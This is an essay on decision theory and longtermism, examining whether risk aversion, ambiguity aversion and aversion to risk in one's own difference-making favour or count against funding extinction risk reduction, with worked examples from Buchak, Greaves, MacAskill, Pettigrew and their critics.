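# Does risk aversion strengthen or undermine the case for prioritizing extinction risk reduction?

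## What risk aversion means, and why it can favour insurance against catastrophe

Extinction risk reduction means lowering the probability that humanity dies out, for example by tracking asteroids or preparing for pandemics. Philosophers who defend it usually argue that we should prefer the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Because the future could contain an enormous number of lives, even a very small reduction in the probability of extinction can have a very large expected value. Most people, however, are risk averse in at least some of their choices, meaning that they accept a lower average result in return for protection against the worst ones. If altruists may or should be risk averse too, the case for reducing extinction risk could be stronger or weaker than it is on expected value alone.

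The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill put numbers on that calculation in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021; later version in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, which includes preventing extinction, is among the most urgent priorities. Their most cautious estimate is 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, which assumes that people never leave Earth and that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Even then, cutting near-term extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the same cut is worth ten quadrillion. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Spending $100 on health systems that could stop an extinction-level pandemic saves an expected 200 million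 lives on the main estimate, 200 on an intermediate one, and 0.02 on the cautious one, slightly fewer than the bednets save.

Greaves and MacAskill argue, in a short passage, that risk aversion supports the pandemic spending, even though bednets almost certainly do some good and a donation to pandemic preparedness will almost certainly turn out to have changed nothing. The programmes they discuss mitigate catastrophes, and in general "risk aversion strengthens the case for risk mitigation". Homeowners insure against fire because they are risk averse, although the policy will probably never pay out. The claim concerns aversion to spread in how good the world as a whole turns out to be. In an earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill distinguished this from aversion to spread in one's own effect on the world, and thought that only the latter could favour short-term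 giving.

### Two ways to be risk averse

Suppose someone prefers 50 units of some good for certain to an even chance of 25 or 75 units, although the average is the same. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) describes two possible reasons for this preference. One is that extra units are worth less and less to this person, as is familiar with money, so going from 50 to 75 adds less value than going from 25 to 50. Expected utility theory easily accommodates this reason. Under this theory, people maximise the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If utility rises more and more slowly with the amount of the good, the certain 50 units have a higher expected utility than the gamble.

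The other reason is that a person may give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, even if they value every unit as much as the one before. Expected utility theory does not allow this. If the units are units of utility, a maximiser of expected utility must be indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 25 or 75. Buchak denies that rationality requires this indifference. The two reasons are not just different ways of describing the same preferences, since they can lead to different choices. The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern in which many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble that offers a chance of five million and a small chance of nothing, yet choose the chance of five million when both options are unlikely to pay out. No utility function can reproduce that pattern under expected utility theory, but extra weight on worse outcomes can.

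Buchak's own rule is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. A trip to the beach illustrates how it works. The trip has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. We can also calculate this by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible gain multiplied by its probability. The traveller gets at least 2 whatever happens, has a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more, and has a 0.4 chance of a further 3, so the total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

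REU keeps the climb but changes the weights. It passes each probability of doing at least so well through a risk function, r, before using it. With r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. In general, for outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, ordered from worst to best, and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

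The risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. If it is a straight line, REU is the same as expected utility. If it is convex, as p² is, it shrinks small chances of doing better proportionally more than large ones, and the person is risk averse about utility itself. With r(p) = p², the even chance of 25 or 75 units of utility is worth 25 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5, well below its expected utility of 50.

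One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. When r is strictly increasing, REU always ranks the dominating option higher, however risk-averse the person is. This is because the formula uses only the chances of reaching at least a given level, and the dominating option raises some of them and lowers none. The result can fail if r is not strictly increasing. Someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome, a rule called maximin, in effect has a risk function that stays at 0 for every probability below 1. That person sees no benefit in making a catastrophe less likely as long as it remains possible.

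### Three programmes with the same expected utility

Buchak compares three kinds of programme to see what these attitudes imply for charity. A steady increase programme, such as bednets or cash transfers to poor households, is certain or nearly certain to make the world slightly better. Existential insurance lowers the probability of a massively bad event, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons tries to do. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of something massively good but unlikely. Buchak's example is SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars.

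The bad event has utility −100, the good event 100, and the neutral state, in which neither happens, 0. Insurance shifts 0.01 of probability from the bad event to the neutral state. The lottery ticket shifts 0.01 from the neutral state to the good event. The steady programme leaves the probabilities unchanged and adds slightly more than 1 unit of utility in the neutral state, so its expected gain is exactly 1. Since each programme adds 1 to expected utility, an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them.

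Buchak leaves the probabilities of the three events open. As an illustration, let them be 0.1 for the bad event, 0.8 for the neutral state and 0.1 for the good event, with r(p) = p². Without any programme, the world's REU is −100 + 0.90² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = −18. The programmes change it as follows.

| Programme | Effect | REU afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | chance of −100 falls from 0.10 to 0.09 | −100 + 0.91² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = −16.19 | 1.81 |
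| Steady increase | neutral state rises from 0 to 1.25 | −100 + 0.90² × 101.25 + 0.10² × 98.75 = −17.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | chance of 100 rises from 0.10 to 0.11 | −100 + 0.90² × 100 + 0.11² × 100 = −17.79 | 0.21 |

Every programme stochastically dominates doing nothing, so anyone with a strictly increasing risk function prefers each of them to doing nothing. But the programmes have equal expected utility, so none dominates another, and their ranking depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. The insurance raises the chance of escaping catastrophe from 0.90 to 0.91, where p² is steep, while the lottery ticket raises the chance of the best outcome from 0.10 to 0.11, where p² is nearly flat. Both shift 0.01 of probability to an outcome 100 units better, yet the insurance counts for more than eight times as much.

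This ranking does not depend on REU. Buchak points out that moving probability from the middle towards both extremes, while keeping the average fixed, can turn the insurance into the steady programme and the steady programme into the lottery ticket. Anyone who dislikes such spreading will therefore rank the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. Diminishing value produces the same ranking. If −100, 0 and 100 are amounts of welfare w, and the value of each is the square root of w + 100, the expected gains are 0.100 for the insurance, 0.050 for the steady programme and 0.041 for the lottery ticket. So Greaves and MacAskill seem right that the choice of theory of risk aversion matters little for the direction of the effect.

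The effect is lopsided. With r(p) = p², a slice of probability can count for at most twice its ordinary weight, however terrible the outcome it removes, while a small chance of a gain can lose nearly all its weight. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill's discussion of tiny probabilities, one can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion, which saves a million lives in expectation. If the quintillion are doomed unless the gamble succeeds, the weight of success falls to one in a trillion trillion, and the gamble is worth a millionth of a life. If they are instead safe except for a one-in-a-trillion danger, which the gamble would remove, it is worth about two million lives. The expected value is the same in both cases, but the risk-weighted value differs because it depends on what would happen without the gamble.

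Very extreme risk aversion can favour a small, certain gain over insurance against catastrophe. Buchak considers a programme that adds exactly 1 unit in every state, including the catastrophe. The programme slightly improves the worst outcome, while insurance that makes the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out leaves that outcome unchanged. A maximin chooser therefore prefers the programme ("If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!"). With the illustrative probabilities and a risk function of the form pⁿ, where n is a whole number, the uniform gain beats the insurance only when n is at least 38. A person with n = 38 would give the better side of a fair coin a weight of less than one in 200 billion.

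### When the probabilities are unknown

All this assumes that donors know how much a programme changes the odds, which they do not for nuclear disarmament or pandemic preparedness. Many people also dislike unknown probabilities. Offered a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion, they often prefer the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they are betting on. This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. A person can be ambiguity averse without being risk averse, and vice versa.

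Buchak models it with a rule called α-maximin. The chooser works with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, calculates the option's expected utility under each, and mixes the extremes:

value = (1 − α) × lowest expected utility + α × highest expected utility

Anyone who gives the highest expected utility a weight α below 0.5, and the lowest the remaining weight, is ambiguity averse. If different forecasts give a beach trip expected utilities between 3.3 and 4.7, a person with α = 0.25 values the trip at 0.75 × 3.3 + 0.25 × 4.7 = 3.65.

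Suppose now that the insurance lowers the probability of the bad event by an uncertain amount between 0.005 and 0.015, centred on the old figure of 0.01. Its expected gain then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and with α = 0.25 it is worth 0.75. The lottery ticket, with the same range, is also worth 0.75, because under this rule it makes no difference whether the uncertain benefit falls in good states or bad ones. The steady programme has no such uncertainty and keeps its full gain of 1. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours the steady programme over both others, while risk aversion favours the insurance over the steady programme. For someone with both attitudes, the result depends on the relative strength of the two and the width of the range. The next table uses r(p) = p² for risk aversion and α = 0.25 for ambiguity aversion.

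| Attitude | Insurance | Steady increase | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risk averse only | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguity averse only, change of 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Both, change of 0.005 to 0.015 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Both, change of 0 to 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Buchak calls it surprising that, among programmes with the same average outcome, only ambiguity aversion can make the steady one the best choice. On this model, then, the common hunch that cautious donors should stick to proven health charities can be supported by ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, but not by risk aversion.

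Even that support is weaker than the table suggests, because in the table the probability of catastrophe is known and only the programme is ambiguous. Greaves and MacAskill object that the risk of extinction is itself highly ambiguous, with published estimates running from around 1% to 50%. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness makes the state of the world more ambiguous, and it might make it less so. They imagine someone who already stands to win $100 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn, and who may add a bet on black from either urn. An ambiguity-averse person would bet on black from the unknown urn, since one of the two bets is then sure to pay.

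The same thing can happen with insurance. Suppose that the probability of the bad event is anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, that the probability of the good event stays at 0.1, and that the programme cuts the probability of the bad event by a tenth, whatever that probability is. The reduction again lies between 0.005 and 0.015. But now the programme does most where the risk is highest, and an ambiguity-averse chooser gives that case the most weight. With α = 0.25, the programme's value rises from 0.75 to 1.25, which is more than that of a programme that adds 1 unit in every state. Greaves and MacAskill also regard ambiguity aversion as irrational, though they acknowledge that this is disputed.

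### What the comparison takes for granted

Buchak assumes equal expected utility to isolate the effect of attitudes to risk and ambiguity, and says that real programmes will rarely satisfy this assumption. When expected utilities differ, the rankings show only the direction in which each attitude shifts the comparison. How much that shift matters depends heavily on the estimate of the future's size. On the main estimate, pandemic spending beats bednets by a factor of billions, so doubling its value doesn't change the ranking. On the cautious estimate, pandemic spending saves 0.02 lives per $100 and bednets save 0.025, so a risk function like p² could put pandemic spending ahead.

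Buchak also leaves open whether altruists should be risk averse. Donors might follow their own attitudes to risk, those of the people they hope to help, or an objective standard, and philosophers have defended both risk aversion and risk neutrality as that standard. Since many people are averse to both risk and ambiguity, Buchak expects several of these approaches to favour caution. But people also commonly give extra weight to small chances of large gains, and donors who did so would find the lottery ticket more attractive.

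The remaining assumption is that the bad event is far worse than the rest of the status quo. Buchak notes that the status quo already includes poverty, unmet health needs and early deaths, so this assumption depends on a particular way of adding up good and bad across lives. Extinction raises a further difficulty, because Greaves and MacAskill's largest totals come from futures that are both immense and unlikely. For example, a 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way contributes at least 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives. Preventing extinction protects the ordinary future, but it also slightly raises the chance of an immense one, so it is partly a gamble on an unlikely but huge gain.

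A small example shows that this can reverse the effect of risk aversion. Let extinction have utility 0 and probability 0.1, a modest future utility 100 and probability 0.89, and a vast future utility 10,000 and probability 0.01. One programme cuts the probability of extinction by 0.01 and leaves the relative chances of the two surviving futures unchanged. It adds 2.10 to expected utility but only 1.83 to REU with r(p) = p². Another programme adds 1 unit in every outcome, and so adds exactly 1 on either measure. Reducing extinction risk is still the better option, but risk aversion narrows its lead from 1.10 to 0.83. Extinction also need not be the worst outcome, since a surviving humanity might face vast misery. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, uses that possibility to argue against this kind of insurance.

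## Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse altruists should hasten extinction

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that, because the future could be long and miserable, even moderately risk-averse altruists who care about total happiness should pay to hasten extinction. Pettigrew means this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice to donors, and remains agnostic about what we should conclude from it in the 2024 version in *The Monist*.

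### The model

A donor with a large sum of money can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, or give to the Quiet End Foundation. The Happy Future Fund is an imaginary charity that lowers the probability of extinction in the coming century by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. Either donation changes the probability of each future in which humanity survives in proportion to what it was before.

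Pettigrew measures value as total human pleasure minus total human pain, and one unit is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live like this for a billion years, which comes to 10<sup>19</sup> units. The long miserable future is just as long, with equally intense pain instead of pleasure. Extinction has a small positive value because people live mediocre lives until it happens. Pettigrew groups all other possibilities into a middling future, worth as much as ten excellent years for ten billion people.

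The last two columns of the table, calculated from Pettigrew's figures, show how a gift to the Happy Future Fund changes expected utility and REU (with r(p) = p<sup>1.5</sup>), in millions of units.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Change in expected utility | Change in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 0.99 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
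| Extinction | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | | | +1,001 | −8.9 |

By expected utility, the gift is worth about a billion years of excellent life. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add around 7,000 years of life. By REU, the gift is worse than doing nothing. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effects, so it becomes the best of the three options. The risk aversion here is not extreme. Someone with this risk function values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units, and an 80% chance of 100 at about 72.

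### Why the ranking reverses

Preventing extinction adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, but REU more than cancels this advantage. It raises the weight of the miserable future, the worst outcome, from 1 in ten million to 1.5 in ten million, and lowers the weight of the happy future, the best outcome, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The reversal therefore comes almost entirely from the heavy discount that a convex risk function applies to small chances of very good outcomes, and owes little to extra concern about misery.

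In Pettigrew's model, extinction ranks between the best and worst outcomes, whereas the bad event in Buchak's existential insurance is the worst outcome. Preventing extinction moves probability mostly to the middling future but also a little to each extreme, and a risk-averse chooser dislikes that kind of spreading.

A rough approximation, which is not Pettigrew's own, shows how much risk aversion the reversal needs. With r(p) = p<sup>k</sup>, hastening extinction beats preventing it when

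P(miserable) × its badness > P(happy)<sup>k</sup> × its goodness

The left side is 10<sup>12</sup> and the right side is 10<sup>19 − 5k</sup>, so k has to be above about 1.4.

### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests the result under other assumptions. If the probability of extinction is one in six, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimates, rather than the model's 1%, hastening extinction is still the best option for anyone with k of at least 1.5. The same is true if the donation changes the probability of extinction by much more or much less. These changes matter little because neither quantity appears in the approximation. Counting animals or artificial minds also makes little difference, because they could suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one.

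Other changes do weaken the result. The happy future might contain goods, such as art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. Hastening extinction still ranks higher if these goods multiply the happy future's value by 2.5 at k = 1.5, or by 8 at k = 1.6, but large enough increases favour prevention. The money might also improve whatever future there is. Pettigrew supposes that both charities spend some of it on this, multiplying the odds of a middling future relative to a miserable one by n, and those of a happy future by 2n. At k = 1.5, prevention ranks higher after a small increase in n. At k = 1.7, hastening ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still does when n is 9.

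Pettigrew concedes, in a reply to comments on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a version of the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the result is "reasonably sensitive" to the probability of the miserable future, but says greater risk aversion can make up for a lower probability. In the model, moderate risk aversion can do this only down to a probability of about one in 100 million, a tenth of Pettigrew's figure. Below that, the middling future outweighs the misery, and it is so likely that moderate risk aversion hardly discounts it. If the probability of misery were one in a billion, hastening extinction would be the better choice only with k above about 229.

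The value of the middling future matters just as much, but Pettigrew holds it fixed in the plots. This future has a 99% probability but is worth only a hundred-millionth as much as the happy one. If it were worth 200 excellent years for ten billion people instead of ten, k would have to be about 69 before hastening extinction came out better.

The argument also depends heavily on the happy future having a tiny probability. Suppose the happy future has a probability of 10% and the miserable future 0.1%, so that the first is still a hundred times more likely. Hastening extinction then requires k above 3, and someone that cautious would value an even chance of 100 units or nothing at less than 12.5 units. So risk aversion can favour extinction on some assumptions about the future, but whether it does depends on numbers that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

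### From risk-averse donors to everyone

So far, the argument applies only to donors who are themselves risk averse. Pettigrew thinks it extends to everyone, and begins with an example of eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where a fall would drag down and badly injure the whole group. All eight agree on how likely and how good or bad each outcome would be. But three are risk averse and would want to turn back, while the other five would want to go on. The leader knows this and has no time to consult them. Pettigrew's intuition is that the leader should turn back, and that we should therefore give extra weight to the more cautious attitudes when our choices could harm other people.

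Buchak had already proposed a rule for such cases, the Risk Principle. When choosing for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. According to Mogensen (2024, *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, *Noûs*), Buchak thinks it is reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. With r(p) = p<sup>k</sup>, that limit is a k of about 2.6, well above the 1.4 at which hastening extinction becomes the better choice. Since we do not know the risk attitudes of future people, Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious in choices that mainly affect them, and applies this to climate policy.

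Pettigrew considers the Risk Principle too strict. It would forbid us to take a risk on an acquaintance's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would object. Applied to groups, it could let a few very cautious citizens block nuclear power. Pettigrew's amended version covers only choices that might cause harm. It requires us to combine the attitudes to risk that the affected people have or might have, considering how likely each attitude is but giving extra weight to the cautious ones, for example by taking a weighted average of their risk functions. Different people will exist in each of the four futures, but most people today are risk averse, and Pettigrew expects this to continue. The combined risk function might therefore be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, even if the donor is risk neutral.

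Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, also published in *The Monist*, doubt that the hiker example supports any such principle. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the intuition more naturally. This duty also fits other cases better. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk may still perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient has agreed to it. And we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew's principle gets the raffle ticket right only because it is restricted to harmful choices, whereas consent and harm account for all three cases directly.

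Another problem is that our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes to risk they will have. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a parent can have a child now who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who will grow up risk averse. Or the parent can wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the risk attitude of the child it produces, because a risk-averse person would wait and a risk-loving person would take the gamble.

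We might try to avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we took it. But suppose a child would have an even chance of a happy or unhappy life in either the suburbs or the city, and that growing up in the city is slightly less pleasant but makes people love risk. Under this rule, the parent should choose the city, because the child raised there would think better of the gamble. Pettigrew offers a more limited rule, on which we should reject a risky option if we would reject it on behalf of each possible population taken separately. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition will rarely hold, and that the puzzles return even if all the possible populations are risk averse but to different degrees.

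### Whether utilitarians can defer to other people's caution

Mogensen raises a different objection, about how the Risk Principle fits with the longtermist ethics that Pettigrew is testing. Pettigrew (2023) gives an illustration in *Utilitarianism and risk*, a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units for certain, or one of them can get 5 and the other nothing, depending on whether the stock market rises. Both are risk averse enough to prefer the certain 2. But the gamble produces a total of 5 units whatever happens, and the safe option only 4. Anyone who applies a risk function to total utility will therefore take the gamble, even if Asa and Bea share that function.

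Mogensen thinks this defeats the purpose of the principle. If we adopt people's risk attitudes out of respect for them, we can hardly use those attitudes to justify something that none of them wants. It would be more respectful to calculate each person's REU separately and then combine the results. But this method can favour one option over another even when the two are certain to produce equally good outcomes. The total utilitarians whom Pettigrew addresses cannot accept that, because they judge actions only by the value of their outcomes.

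Pettigrew answers that we owe people a justification of the risk function we use, not of the choice itself. He argues that utilitarianism specifies which outcomes to value but leaves open how to pursue them under uncertainty, so adopting the risk attitudes of the people affected fills that gap without adding to what we value. Mogensen objects that if the pursuit of good outcomes leaves several risk functions open, it gives us no reason to prefer other people's to our own, so a duty to use theirs must have some other basis.

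Combining each person's REU also fails when we do not know who will exist. A person who would never live in some possible outcomes has no level of welfare in them, so that person's REU is undefined. This is true of nearly everyone in the far future. If we considered only people who are certain to exist, the principle would hardly apply to extinction. We could give non-existence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist have any level of welfare.

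A more elaborate method calculates each person's REU assuming a given population exists, adds these up, and then takes the REU across the possible populations. Mogensen shows that this can count an extra happy life as a loss. In an example with three equally likely states and r(p) = p², adding a person with a life worth living to one state lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. Two of the states then have the same population, so the method merges them and applies the risk function twice, once within the merged states and once across populations. Mogensen knows of no way to combine people's attitudes to risk that respects them when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies. This is a serious problem for the claim that everyone should hasten extinction, but it does not affect donors who are themselves risk averse.

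### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

Even for those donors, hastening extinction may be a poor way to avoid misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we could work directly against what might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If this lowers the probability of a miserable future by as much as the Quiet End Foundation would, that probability moves to the middling and happy futures instead of to extinction. Both are better than extinction, so the direct approach stochastically dominates, and no attitude to risk that respects dominance could favour the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew's model does not include a charity that works only on preventing misery.

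Hastening extinction could still be better if it reduced the risk of misery far more cheaply, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suspect that it would increase that risk. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement does not expect that to happen. The realistic methods are violent or reckless, such as building weapons for a future great-power war, burning fossil fuels as fast as possible, or rushing to develop advanced AI. Each could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off. In the model, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion, and at k = 1.5, an even smaller added risk of misery would make its work worse than doing nothing.

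### Whether to blame the decision theory

Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value, or with judging actions by their consequences. One commenter on the forum post blames REU instead. The commenter argues that most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future is much more likely, and that this counts heavily against REU if it is supposed to describe reasonable caution. Pettigrew replies that expected utility theory is no more intuitive here, since it can require us to let a million people die for a tiny increase in the probability of a billion-year future. The commenter answers that expected utility theory has other arguments in its favour, while the case for REU rests largely on its fit with intuition. Pettigrew notes that Buchak does offer a separate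 argument for REU.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another odd consequence of REU. Suppose that civilisations on Earth and on a nearby planet will either all become utopias, with probability 0.7, or all become dystopias, with probability 0.3. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. With r(p) = p², two dead planets are worth 0 and two living ones −4, so extinction on both planets is better than survival on both. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone, or it can wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation there, and then die out whether or not the technology works. Dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting only adds a chance to cancel a gamble that is worth less than a dead planet. Waiting is worth less because the chance of cancelling the gamble creates a middle outcome, which cuts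 the weight of utopia from 0.49 to 0.12 but the weight of dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to abandon REU.

Abandoning it would not entirely remove Pettigrew's problem. Under expected utility theory with diminishing value, and with Pettigrew's probabilities, hastening extinction would still have the higher expected utility if the loss in going from extinction to the miserable future were more than roughly a hundred times the gain in going from extinction to the happy one.

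## Risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself

Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing extinction does the most good in expectation, but the chance that her gift decides whether humanity survives may be one in a trillion trillion. So she prefers a global health charity, which is much more likely to do a modest amount of good. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues report anecdotally that many donors share this preference and explain it as risk aversion.

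That explanation works only if Evie is averse to spread in how much better her action makes the world than doing nothing would. Greaves and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion. Aversion to spread in how good the world turns out gives her no such reason, because a gift that almost certainly changes nothing barely affects that spread.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two attitudes differ. Suppose the world is worth a million units if humanity survives and 0 if it dies out, and that the probability of extinction is 10%. The health gift adds 1 unit whatever happens. The other gift lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. With r(p) = p², the gifts have the following values.

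| What Evie evaluates | Health gift | Extinction gift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 10 |
| REU of the world's total value | 1 | 18 |
| REU of the difference she makes | 1 | 0.0001 |

If Evie applies the risk function to total value, the extinction gift raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.90001, where p² is steep. If she applies it to the difference she makes herself, the gift is a one-in-100,000 chance of gaining a million units, which p² weights at one in ten billion.

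Aversion to spread in total value can still count against preventing extinction, as it does in Pettigrew's model. But that result depends on how value is distributed across the possible futures, so it would hold even for a donor who was certain to change the outcome.

Difference-making risk aversion may also explain why some donors split their money between charities. Another donor in the paper, Mustafa, thinks each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If those chances are independent, giving to both cuts the risk of achieving nothing to 25%. Greaves and colleagues think this reason for splitting also depends on caring about the difference one makes oneself. Buchak is more favourable to splitting, and argues that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each justify it.

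### Turning down a better prospect for the world

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. Their example "Swap and sweeten" involves a fair coin and a small bonus, x.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
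|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

Suppose option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 20 + x, where x is positive. B therefore stochastically dominates A. But A is sure to make a difference of 10, while B might make none, so a person who is risk averse about the difference they make will choose A if x is small enough.

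The bonus does not have to be very small. If the person's utility is the square root of the difference made, A is worth √10 and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so the person prefers A whenever x is below 20. The 2022 working paper gives the threshold as 2.5, which is an arithmetical slip. The rule r(p) = p² also gives a threshold of 20. Such a person would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 for the world over an even chance of 10 or 39.

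This is a serious objection to Evie's reason, but it does not show that her choice is wrong. In the illustration above, neither gift dominates the other, because the health gift slightly improves the worst outcome and the extinction gift makes that outcome less likely. However, Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that with enough background uncertainty, many options with higher expected value become dominant.

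### Two careful donors and a worse result

Greaves and colleagues also consider what happens when several people have this attitude. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between two programmes. Safe is certain to save two lives but also does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. If both donors choose Risky, one saves four lives and the other saves none. The table shows the total number of lives saved, minus the harm.

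| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo chooses Safe** | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| **Renzo chooses Risky** | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

If x = 0.5 and r(p) = p², each donor values their own contribution at 1.5 under Safe and 1 under Risky. Both therefore choose Safe and together save the equivalent of 3 lives, when they could have saved 4 for certain.

Benevolent people can also get a worse result than they could have had. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may guess wrong about where the other will go, or may both go to the worse restaurant because each expects the other to be there. A phone call would solve either problem, but it would not help Rio and Renzo, who each prefer Safe whatever the other does. They also agree about the probabilities and which results are better. Greaves and colleagues conclude that the fault must lie in the preference itself, because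 both donors care too much about their own place in the world.

To make this precise, they define strong collective defeat, which occurs when people agree on the probabilities, yet every stable combination of their choices is certain to turn out no better, and possibly worse, than some other available combination. A combination is stable if nobody would prefer to change their own choice alone. Expected utility maximisers with the same utilities and probabilities cannot suffer this defeat, because the combination with the highest expected utility is stable.

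But people who care only about total value can also suffer collective defeat if some are more risk averse than others. In another of the paper's examples, Hong is averse to spread in the total number of lives saved and Liu is risk neutral. If both choose A, they save 50 or 150 lives, depending on a coin toss. Each prefers B whatever the other does, but if both choose B, they save slightly fewer lives however the coin lands. Greaves and colleagues suggest that benevolence may require one particular degree of risk aversion, or that Hong and Liu have merely failed to coordinate their attitudes. They accept that the argument from collective defeat is not conclusive. Since people do differ in how risk averse they are, collective defeat seems a weaker objection to difference-making risk aversion than the violation of dominance.

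Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make as a pair. But it is hard to see why they should stop at two people. If they included everyone, they would care about something close to how good the world is.

A person can be averse to ambiguity about the difference they make without violating stochastic dominance. Under any single set of probabilities, the expected difference an action makes is the world's expected value with the action minus its expected value without it. The expected value without the action is the same for every option, so an option that dominates another also makes a larger expected difference under every set of probabilities the person considers.

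Collective defeat can still occur. Suppose Bussaba bets on black and Rochana bets on red, and each can use an urn with equal numbers of black and red balls or one with an unknown mixture. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. If the probability of drawing either colour from the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, the α-maximin rule with α = 0.25 values a bet on that urn at 4.7 lives and a bet on the known urn at 5. Both women therefore choose the known urn and save 10 lives between them, although they would have been certain to save 10.5 if both had chosen the unknown urn. Ambiguity, like risk, gives donors like Evie a reason to avoid extinction prevention only if they are thinking about the difference they make themselves.

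### Meaning, and other ways to measure a difference

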